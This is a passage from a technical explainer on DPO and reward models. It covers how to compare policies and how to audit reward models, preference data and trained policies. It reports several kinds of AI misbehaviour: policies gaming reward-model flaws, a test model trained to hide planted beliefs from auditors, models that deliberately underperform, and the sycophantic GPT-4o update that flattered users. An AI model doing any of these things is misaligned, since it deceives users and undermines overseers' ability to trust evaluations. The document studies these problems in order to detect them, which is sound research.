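| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 58.0% | 3.7% |
| DPO that also imitates preferred answers | 66.5% | 5.8% |
| DPO with a stronger penalty on drift ($\chi$-PO) | 67.2% | 6.9% |
| DPO with importance weights | 74.0% | 6.3% |

The weighting improved modestly on DPO in both tests, but $\chi$-PO did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2. The weights only reduce the effect of pairs that no longer resemble what the policy writes, so they cannot add information about answers outside the data.

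Other methods explicitly penalise drift from the reference policy. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) found that changing $\beta$ in DPO did not predictably limit drift, and that quality collapsed when $\beta$ was 0.01. Their loss adds a penalty that holds the labelled answers near their original probabilities, and a stronger penalty consistently kept the policy closer to the reference. Fisch and colleagues added a penalty to DPO's loss for making the reference policy's answers too unlikely. This penalty gives training a finite stopping point without a reward model, but in their summary tests it did no better than the methods that learned from explicit scores.

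## Comparing policies with one fixed reward model

Training usually leaves a developer with several candidate policies, such as the checkpoints of one run or the results of several values of $\beta$. Because of over-optimisation, the last checkpoint may be worse than an earlier one, so the developer has to rank them. A reward model makes this cheap. The developer freezes it, has each policy answer the same prompts, and averages the scores. Under a reward model $\hat r$, a policy $\pi$ scores

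$$J_{\hat r}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big].$$

### Why the unknown constant does no harm

Comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward, so even a perfectly fitted reward model equals the true reward plus an unknown constant for each prompt, $\hat r(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. For two policies,

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi_1)-J_{\hat r}(\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_1}r(x,y)+c(x)\big)-\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_2}r(x,y)+c(x)\big)\Big]=J_r(\pi_1)-J_r(\pi_2).$$

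The constant a reward model adds to its scores for a prompt is the same for every answer, so it appears unchanged in both policies' average scores and cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. This works only if both policies answer the same prompts. If the constants average 3 on one policy's prompts and 1 on the other's, the comparison is wrong by 2 points.

For a robot, the constant is added at every step, so it cancels only if all episodes have the same length. Suppose a hopping robot's episode ends when it falls, and the unknown constant is −1 per step. Without discounting, the constant subtracts 1,000 points from a policy that stays upright for 1,000 steps, but only 100 from one that falls after 100 steps.

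DPO's implicit reward also equals the true reward plus a constant for each prompt, $-\beta\log Z(x)$, so the same proof covers it. In the three-answer example from the DPO derivation, the reference policy's average true reward is 0.70 and the optimal policy's is 1.35. Under the implicit reward, the averages are −0.33 and 0.32, so the gap is 0.65 in both cases. A DPO policy can therefore score other policies if its training reached the optimum and the developer freezes both it and its reference policy.

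### Why a DPO policy cannot grade itself

If a frozen DPO policy $\pi$ scores the answers of some other policy $\mu$ to a prompt, the average is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]=\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

If $\pi$ grades its own answers, then $\mu=\pi$, the second divergence is zero, and the average is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is never negative. If it grades the reference policy, the first divergence is zero and the average is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is never positive. The policy therefore always appears to have improved on its reference, by

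$$\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

The true reward doesn't appear in this expression. The table applies the expression to the three-answer example and adds two more policies, one learned from the correct labels with $\beta$ at 0.5 and the other learned with $\beta$ at 1 from labels with every preference reversed.

| Policy | True average reward | Average under the frozen implicit reward of the $\beta=1$ policy | Average under its own implicit reward |
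|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | −0.33 | – |
| DPO, $\beta=1$ | 1.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.5$ | 1.76 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| DPO, $\beta=1$, reversed labels | 0.26 | −0.77 | 0.19 |

The fixed reward model ranks all four policies correctly, but the policies' own implicit rewards do not. Training on reversed labels lowers the true average reward by 0.44, yet under its own implicit reward the resulting policy scores 0.19 and the reference scores −0.25, an apparent gain of 0.44.

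The self-grades of two DPO policies are also on different scales, because each policy has its own $\beta$ and $Z(x)$. Subtracting the self-grades of the two correctly trained policies gives a gap of about 0.1, but the true gap is about 0.4.

For IPL, the reward scale changes within a single run because of the drift that Hejna and Sadigh describe, so a higher average reward at a later checkpoint doesn't prove that the behaviour has improved. A developer could freeze the Q-function and $V$ from one checkpoint and use them to score recordings of every policy, but the frozen rewards would keep any errors still present at that checkpoint.

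### Why the training reward model is biased too

An explicit reward model is similarly biased towards a policy trained against it. The KL penalty is zero for the reference policy, so if training succeeds, the trained policy's average score must exceed the reference policy's by at least $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, however poor the reward model is.

The size of the bias is easy to estimate when $\beta$ is large and training changes the policy only slightly. Then $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is close to $1+\hat r/\beta$, and training raises the average of any quantity $f$ by about

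$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,\hat r)}{\beta},$$

with the covariance taken over the reference policy's answers. Write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, $\hat r=r+e$. Suppose $r$ has variance 1, $e$ has variance 0.5, the two are unrelated, and $\beta$ is 5. The learned score then rises by 1.5/5 = 0.30 and the true reward by 1/5 = 0.20.

A held-out scorer, which played no part in training, can remove this bias. If its errors are unrelated to $r$ and to the first model's errors, it measures the correct gain of 0.20. If the two models' errors have a covariance of 0.25, it measures 0.25. Two reward models that share labels and a starting checkpoint probably share many errors, so a held-out scorer should differ in both. The scorer also loses its independence with use, because a developer who tries hundreds of checkpoints and keeps the one it scores highest is exploiting its errors,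 as best-of-n does.

A reward model's starting checkpoint can also favour one policy over another. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used reward models built on three model families to score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own family higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight, but a reward model built on Llama is a poor choice for comparing a Llama policy with a Qwen policy.

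Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a misleading training score in *R-Align*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy twice, each time against a different reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing between two answers. The training score rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, one policy kept improving while the other's scores collapsed.

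### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A developer may also want to know whether a learned reward is good before choosing a policy, or whether two reward models would lead to the same behaviour. The usual test is to train a policy on the reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good reward fails this test if the learning algorithm fails, and that a bad reward can pass. For example, if a person prefers A to B to C, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the policy still chooses A. If A later becomes unavailable, the policy chooses C, the worst of the three.

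Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the rewards directly. This is difficult because very different rewards can produce the same best behaviour. For example, potential shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged while adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. The robot arm earns 0 for reaching, 0 for gripping and 1 for lifting, with $\gamma$ at 0.9. If $\Phi$ is 0 at the start, 1 beside the can, 2 when gripping it and 0 at the end, the rewards become 0.9, 0.8 and −1. The discounted total is 0.9 + 0.72 − 0.81 = 0.81, the same as before, although the lift now earns a negative reward.

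EPIC removes shaping by converting each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are randomly drawn states and actions. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions (moves from one state to the next). The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

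The EPIC distance is 0 between equivalent rewards, about 0.71 between unrelated ones and 1 between opposite ones. For a chatbot whose episode ends after one answer, the terms with $\gamma$ disappear, and the standard form of a reward is the score minus the average score for that prompt. Subtracting the average removes the unknown constant in a DPO policy's implicit reward, so EPIC could compare that reward with an explicit reward model.

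Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most proportional to its distance from the true reward. They also trained policies to steer around a wall to a goal, first in the original maze and then in one with the wall moved. The rewards came from preference comparisons, from demonstrations, or from the researchers, who designed one called Mirage to make the distance measure fail. Mirage matches the true reward except at one rarely visited spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Returns closer to zero are better.

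| Reward | Distance, random movements | Distance, expert movements | Distance, mixture of both | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

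For the learned rewards, EPIC distances predicted performance in both mazes. For Mirage, only the mixed sample revealed the problem, because random and expert movements rarely reached the spot where the rewards differ. So EPIC, like an accuracy test, can't detect errors in places the sample doesn't cover.

Later measures address other weaknesses. EPIC's standard form averages over random pairs of states, including pairs that no action connects, where a learned reward may be badly wrong. DARD, from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), uses only transitions that can happen. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst possible policies. The family of measures it introduces gives both an upper and a lower limit on that loss. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards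 in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC measure. In a continuous robot task, however, sampling noise gave two equivalent rewards a STARC distance of 0.90 instead of 0, but the measure still ranked the rewards correctly.

Researchers still use EPIC to grade predicted rewards, for example in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026), but it doesn't always predict how well a policy will train. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied systems in which a language model writes reward code for simulated robots, trains policies on it and revises the code. The rank correlation between a reward's distance from the benchmark's own reward and the trained policy's score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another. One likely reason is that each policy trained for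 a limited number of steps, so its score depended on how easy the reward was to learn from as well as on what the reward favoured.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts good policies

Nobody has the true reward for language models, so researchers test reward models on answers whose quality they already know. The first widely used test, *RewardBench* (2024), ranked DPO policies by their implicit rewards alongside explicit reward models. *RewardBench 2* is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For most prompts, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% on those prompts. The best model in the 2025 results, with 8 billion parameters, scored 84% overall but 66% on precise instructions.

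Malik and colleagues also tested whether these scores predict how well reward models work in use. For best-of-n, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from one 8-billion-parameter policy, on tasks that included maths, code and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

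| Reward models used for PPO | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from the same family, trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the same family, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from another model family | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

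The benchmark identified very bad reward models but did not separate adequate ones from good ones. The three highest-scoring models barely improved the policy because they came from a different model family than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

The two tests probably differ because PPO moves the policy further from the kind of answers in the benchmark than best-of-16 does. Other studies of policy training have also found weak links:

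- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation, among the top models, between RewardBench scores and the quality of the trained policies.
- In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a higher RewardBench score did not reliably give a better policy. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model mostly made answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable and gave better results.
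- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its own scores and PPO results, compared with 0.14 or less for two rival benchmarks.

The two reward models in Lai and colleagues' experiment scored within 0.7 points of each other on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The researchers then checked the reasons each model gave for its correct verdicts. On one benchmark, 59% of the reasons from the model whose policy collapsed were unsound, compared with 40% for the other model. For example, a reward model may pick the better answer because that answer has bullet points, and a policy can then learn to add bullet points without improving anything else. The language model Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, so the percentages depend on its judgement.

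### AI judges and human votes

A developer who used DPO can still compare policies with an outside evaluator. Research papers often use a general AI judge, such as GPT-4 for AlpacaEval. Such a judge is not always independent of the training data. Lin and colleagues, for example, started with GPT-4's labels and then compared the finished policies on AlpacaEval. The comparison is still informative because both policies had the same advantage.

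General judges don't necessarily beat small reward models. On RewardBench 2 in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%, both below the 8-billion-parameter reward model. When Malik and colleagues asked judges to rate answers one at a time from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several answers the same rating. A company may also withdraw a judge it hosts. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that some methods are hard to reproduce because the models behind them are no longer available.

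That study also compared fixed rewards with people's judgments of robot behavior. Two of the researchers watched videos of trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on simple arm tasks, but only 0.26 on simulated humanoid tasks. On the humanoid tasks, nine of 67 learned policies earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A fixed reward ranks policies consistently, but the ranking can be misleading when the reward is a poor measure of what people want.

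Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, is the best-known public evaluator for comparing chatbots in 2026. According to its *FAQ*, Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. This is the same model used in reward learning, except that it gives one score to each policy instead of each answer. Arena also adds features of an answer's style to the model to separate the effect of style from other influences on the votes.

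Arena's ratings are precise but close together. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed the top model in early September 2026 at 1,507 ± 5 points, from about 27,000 votes. In the report for 16 to 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. On the usual Elo scale, a 7-point lead means that people prefer the leader 51% of the time. They would prefer it only 55% of the time to the models tied for 18th place, which had 1,490 points. A frozen reward model is most useful for comparing the checkpoints of a training run, because no developer could collect 27,000 votes for each one.

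Human votes can also stop being a held-out measure if developers tune models to win them. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses the site and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. LMArena, as the company was then called, defended letting developers test models before release, arguing that it is good if this helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences. That argument works if the goal is to win votes, but if the votes are meant to measure something else, such as accuracy, a tuned model has the same advantage as a policy graded by the reward model it trained against.

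## Inspecting a learned reward for flaws

A developer can't tell from benchmark scores or leaderboard places what a reward model rewards. The two reward models in Lai and colleagues' experiment were almost equally accurate, but one more often picked the better answer for a bad reason. To find such a flaw before a policy learns to exploit it, the developer has to inspect the reward itself.

### One number for any text

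An explicit reward model gives a score to any text, including text that no policy would write. An auditor who suspects that it favours long answers can take an answer $y$, pad it with empty phrases to make $y'$, and compute

$$\Delta=r(x,y')-r(x,y).$$

Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the unknown constant cancels. If $\Delta$ is 1, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the padded answer 73% of the time. Testing a policy for the same flaw takes more work, because the auditor has to collect many answers and separate the effect of length from the effects of their other differences.

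According to Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, one benefit of adding an explicit reward model to DPO and similar methods is that developers can audit it separately from the policy. Lambert had made this argument at length in *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a 2024 post in his newsletter Interconnects. He complained that developers treated the reward model as a by-product of training, although they could query it with any made-up comparison to test for things like bias or a particular viewpoint. A reward model returns a single score, whereas testing a chatbot involves writing prompts and interpreting long replies.

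Lambert also gave a demonstration. He took a public reward model and fed it a sentence one word at a time. Some of the scores were:

| Text so far | Score |
|---|---|
| I love to | 2.17 |
| I love to walk | −0.39 |
| I love to walk the dog | 2.31 |
| I love to walk the dog, what | −0.20 |
| I love to walk the dog, what do you | 2.38 |
| I love to walk the dog, what do you like? | 1.30 |

A fragment that breaks off in the middle of a question got the highest score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer it to the finished question about 75% of the time. Lambert could not explain the jumps in score. Reward models learn from judgements of whole answers, so erratic scores for fragments are only weak evidence about how well this model scores complete answers. Lambert also expected large companies to have much better reward models than this one.

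An auditor can run the same tests on a DPO policy's implicit reward if the developer has kept the reference policy, but the results will be harder to interpret. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards depend heavily on particular words, so a rewritten answer may get a different score even if the feature under test has no effect. Alternatively, Lambert suggests training a reward model on the DPO data just to study the data. This would show what a model can learn from the labels, but the DPO policy may have learned something else.

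### Whether a reward is simpler than a policy

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give a deeper reason to inspect the reward, which is that a goal can be simpler than the behavior that achieves it. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict the turns but knows where the car will end up. The goal in Swamy and colleagues' maze is likewise simpler than the route to it. Michaud and colleagues expect this gap in complexity to widen as AI systems become more capable, because human objectives will stay about as complex as they are now.

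Researchers have tested ways of inspecting learned rewards on simple games. In one game, an agent moves across a grid to a goal block, which appears in one of two corners, and earns a reward of 1 for covering it. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward from recordings of an expert policy, then made a saliency map, which shows how much the network's output changes with each pixel. The output depended almost entirely on the picture after each move. The true reward also depends on the picture before the move, because the agent hides the goal block when it covers it.

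Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, which was to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 otherwise. They drew pictures that could never occur in the game to check:

- With no goal block anywhere, the network gave about 1, and the correct reward was 0.
- With two goal blocks, one of which the agent had just reached, it gave about 0, and the correct reward was 1.
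- With many goal blocks, it gave a large negative number.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mostly on the on-screen score counter. The reward networks learned from the true reward, which should be easier than learning from human comparisons, but they still ended up with rules that nobody intended.

However, the flaws did little harm to the policies. A policy trained on the shortcut reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a version of the game with two goals. In Seaquest without the counter, the learned reward became noisy, but a policy trained on it still scored 540, compared with 934 for the true reward. An auditor who inspects only the reward will raise many false alarms. For example, multiplying every reward by ten changes every output but leaves the best actions the same. Swapping the rewards of the two best states can redirect the policy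 even though it changes the reward only slightly.

The shortcut could still be dangerous elsewhere. If the game contained an object that deleted all the goal blocks, an agent maximizing the learned reward would go to it. The hand-drawn pictures revealed this problem, which tests of the policy in the two existing versions of the game would have missed.

Another option is to build a reward that people can read, such as a decision tree. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that this can reduce performance.

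### Scoring every one-word answer

Language models have finite vocabularies, which allows an unusually thorough test. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

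Even two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens differently. One ranked "LOVE" first and put words for violence and abuse near the bottom. The other ranked "freedom" first, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, and the second scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training caused these low scores, because such words appear more often in the answers that labellers rejected.

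Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For this prompt, the effect was statistically significant in eight of the ten models, and in five after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. A reward model is supposed to judge quality, so Christian and colleagues suspect that it inherited this bias from the original language model.

The method doesn't extend to longer answers because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens has about 65 billion two-token combinations. The researchers instead used an automated search for longer phrases with high and low scores, which again found low scores for mentions of Black people, Jews and gay people. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) question how far the results apply to the prompts people actually write.

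A DPO policy would take less compute to scan than an explicit reward model, which has to score each possible next token separately. One pass through the trained policy and one through the reference policy give the implicit reward of every token at once. But Razin and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the implicit reward does no better than chance on one-token answers that never appeared in the labels, so a scan might not be very informative for most of the vocabulary.

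### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whole answers for five common faults: excess length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate one fault, then rewrote the result to remove that fault. Because GPT-4o wrote both versions, a difference in their scores should come from the fault itself. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per fault, and the majority judgment was used.

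Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the same large preference dataset. They measured skew, the share of pairs in which the model scores the exaggerated version higher, and miscalibration, the share in which it disagrees with the human majority.

A reward model can strongly favour a feature without disagreeing much with people. The models chose the answer formatted as a list 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time, but this doesn't show that formatting was the worse fault, because people liked lists about as much as the models did. The models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. The average disagreement over all five faults was 39.4%. An auditor can't tell whether a skew is a flaw without knowing what people want, so this kind of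 audit still needs fresh human labels.

The training data explain part of the problem. When only one of two answers used jargon, labellers had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the amount of a fault had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The reward models seem to have turned a slight tendency in the data into a strong one.

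Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had one of the faults. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models already favoured flattering answers less than people did, and the retraining widened that gap. Average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

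### Explanations in words

These tests only find faults that somebody has thought of. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose the faults itself. It reads a prompt and two answers that a reward model has scored, then describes in a sentence each behaviour that might explain the gap. Another language model checks each explanation in both directions:

1. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, whose score should rise.
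2. It removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer, whose score should fall.

He and colleagues first trained the explainer on explanations written by GPT-4o, then used DPO to train it to favour explanations that had passed both checks over those that had not. For one Llama-based reward model, just under half (48.4%) of the best explainer's proposals passed both checks, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's and 21.1% of those from an older method that chose from a fixed list of attributes.

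He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model to identify six ways to raise an answer's score without improving the answer. These include repeating the user's details back, mentioning loosely related topics and, less predictably, using firmer wording, as in "You should expect around 70% accuracy" instead of "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

The researchers also used the explanations to repair the reward models. They rewrote losing answers to include the suspect behaviours and trained the reward models on the new pairs. As a control, they trained copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks.

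| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork (Qwen 3) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data accounted for more than half the improvement in every case. Knowing the flaw added about 3 points for the first two models and almost nothing for the third. Accuracy on a general test of judgement changed by less than 2 points.

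### Why a readable score is not a readable model

A reward model outputs a simple score, but the network behind it is usually a language model with several billion parameters. The network has to represent what an answer means in order to judge it, and that part is as hard to understand as a policy. The airport argument may therefore apply better to a grid game than to a chatbot. Oprea and Bâra make part of the reward readable by adding four measured features to the text: length, toxicity, whether the answer is a refusal, and how closely it matches the prompt. This raised a standard measure of accuracy from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, but most of the score still comes from the network.

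Auditors mostly study a reward model by scoring texts with it, so they learn how it behaves only on the texts they try. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues show how far this can mislead in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the optimisation moved to another flaw. The policy sounded more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell.

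Lamparth and colleagues prove that an auditor can't use scores on a fixed set of test texts to tell whether a bias was removed or relocated, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every text. To tell, the auditor has to examine the trained policy's answers and track several features at once. The result applies to both DPO and training on an explicit reward, so the auditor needs the trained policy with either method. This weakens the case for inspecting the reward alone. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repair methods and found this evidence reported for none of them.

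### Auditing the preference data

Both kinds of method learn from the same labels, which a developer can inspect before training. Movva and colleagues built a tool that finds how winning answers differ from losing ones, without needing a list of features to check. For each pair, it subtracts one answer's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes the difference using about four of 32 features. A language model names the features, and a regression estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

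On average, these features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the labels. They also exposed conflicts between datasets. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, and Anthropic's labellers did not. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, although many of the refused requests were harmful and refusing them was correct.

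Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original data chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing gives 25%. When trained on the corrected labels, it reached 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. They tested the repair only on a reward model, though a DPO policy trained on the corrected labels would presumably benefit too.

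DPO training can also help find bad labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) tracked the implicit rewards of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained on Anthropic's dialogues. By step 1,200, the preferred answer's reward was on average 0.72 higher than the rejected answer's in clean pairs, but 0.22 lower in pairs that a separate check had found to be mislabeled. The model had learned enough from the correct labels to favor, on average, the answers that the wrong labels rejected.

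A data audit shows what a model could learn, but models often learn something stronger or broader. The slight preference for jargon in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data would have looked harmless in an audit. In another dataset, Movva and colleagues found that mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, mostly because the mention was irrelevant to the question. A model trained on such labels might learn to avoid sustainability even when the user asks about it, and only a test of the trained model would show whether it had.

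### Auditing the policy itself

Auditing a policy directly is possible but slow. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues had teams of auditors try to discover a language model's hidden objectives. The organisers had trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models like, such as that they favour chocolate in recipes, and then to hide those beliefs. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. In a later game with models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, the auditors classified only one model in five correctly.

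Auditors also report flaws that aren't there. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an automated auditor questioned models with a planted bias. In about 25% of sessions, it reported that a model favoured nuclear energy, a bias nobody had planted. Running more sessions and flagging a model after any positive result would produce more of these errors.

Diff Mining avoids conversation altogether. It compares the fine-tuned model with the model it started from, on ordinary web text. At each position in the text, both models give every possible next token a logit, the value that the model later converts into a probability. The method computes the change

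$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{start}}(x)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(v|x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every token $v$. It notes the 100 tokens that rose most at each position, and lists those that appear most often across, typically, 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each.

Apart from $c(x)$ and the factor $\beta$, this is DPO's implicit reward for a single token. If the fine-tuned model is a DPO policy and the starting model is its reference policy, Diff Mining ranks possible next tokens exactly as the implicit reward does. A developer who keeps both models can therefore inspect a reward-free policy much as Christian and colleagues inspected reward models, and can do so on realistic text.

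Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a public 70-billion-parameter copy of the model from the auditing game. In one pass, the list of tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. It included "chocolate", the names of several chemical elements, and "Kotlin", a programming language whose code was the subject of one belief. On Spanish and multilingual text, the method produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

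The list only gives an auditor a place to start. An auditor can't tell from the word "chocolate" whether the model likes chocolate, avoids it or just talks about it more. Kocher and colleagues could match the words to the beliefs because the organisers had published the beliefs. The model was also deliberately built as a test case, and the side effects of real preference training may be fainter. But on other test models, the method still beat an older one when the researchers diluted the fine-tuning data with twice as much ordinary text.

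No published study appears to have looked for the same flaw in both a reward model and a reward-free policy trained on the same labels. The closest is a side experiment by Christian and colleagues, who also ranked one-word answers by their probability under fine-tuned language models. The top answers were mostly common words such as "The" and "A", though the researchers note that another prompt might have worked better. They also didn't compare these probabilities with those of a reference policy, which is how an implicit reward is defined. The claim that a reward model is easier to audit therefore rests on argument and on separate studies of the two kinds of system.

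### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a useful test of what a reward audit could have caught. The company finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

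A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains more of the mechanism. OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

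An audit of the combined signal might have caught this before training. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and the user-feedback signal scores it 0.8 points above. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.46. If it has 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.08, and training pushes the policy toward flattery. An auditor with a few hundred pairs of frank and flattering answers could have compared their total scores under the old and new weights and seen the lead switch.

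But the test would have had to include flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet its release checks did not test for it. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse, which a test on single exchanges would miss.

Testing the finished model could also have caught the flaw. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the wider tests looked good. One of those tests measured how much a small group of users liked the new model, partly by the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had begun to reward, so it had much the same blind spot as the training signal. OpenAI afterwards began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Such tests work on any finished policy, whether or not it was trained with a reward model.

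## Correcting a flawed reward

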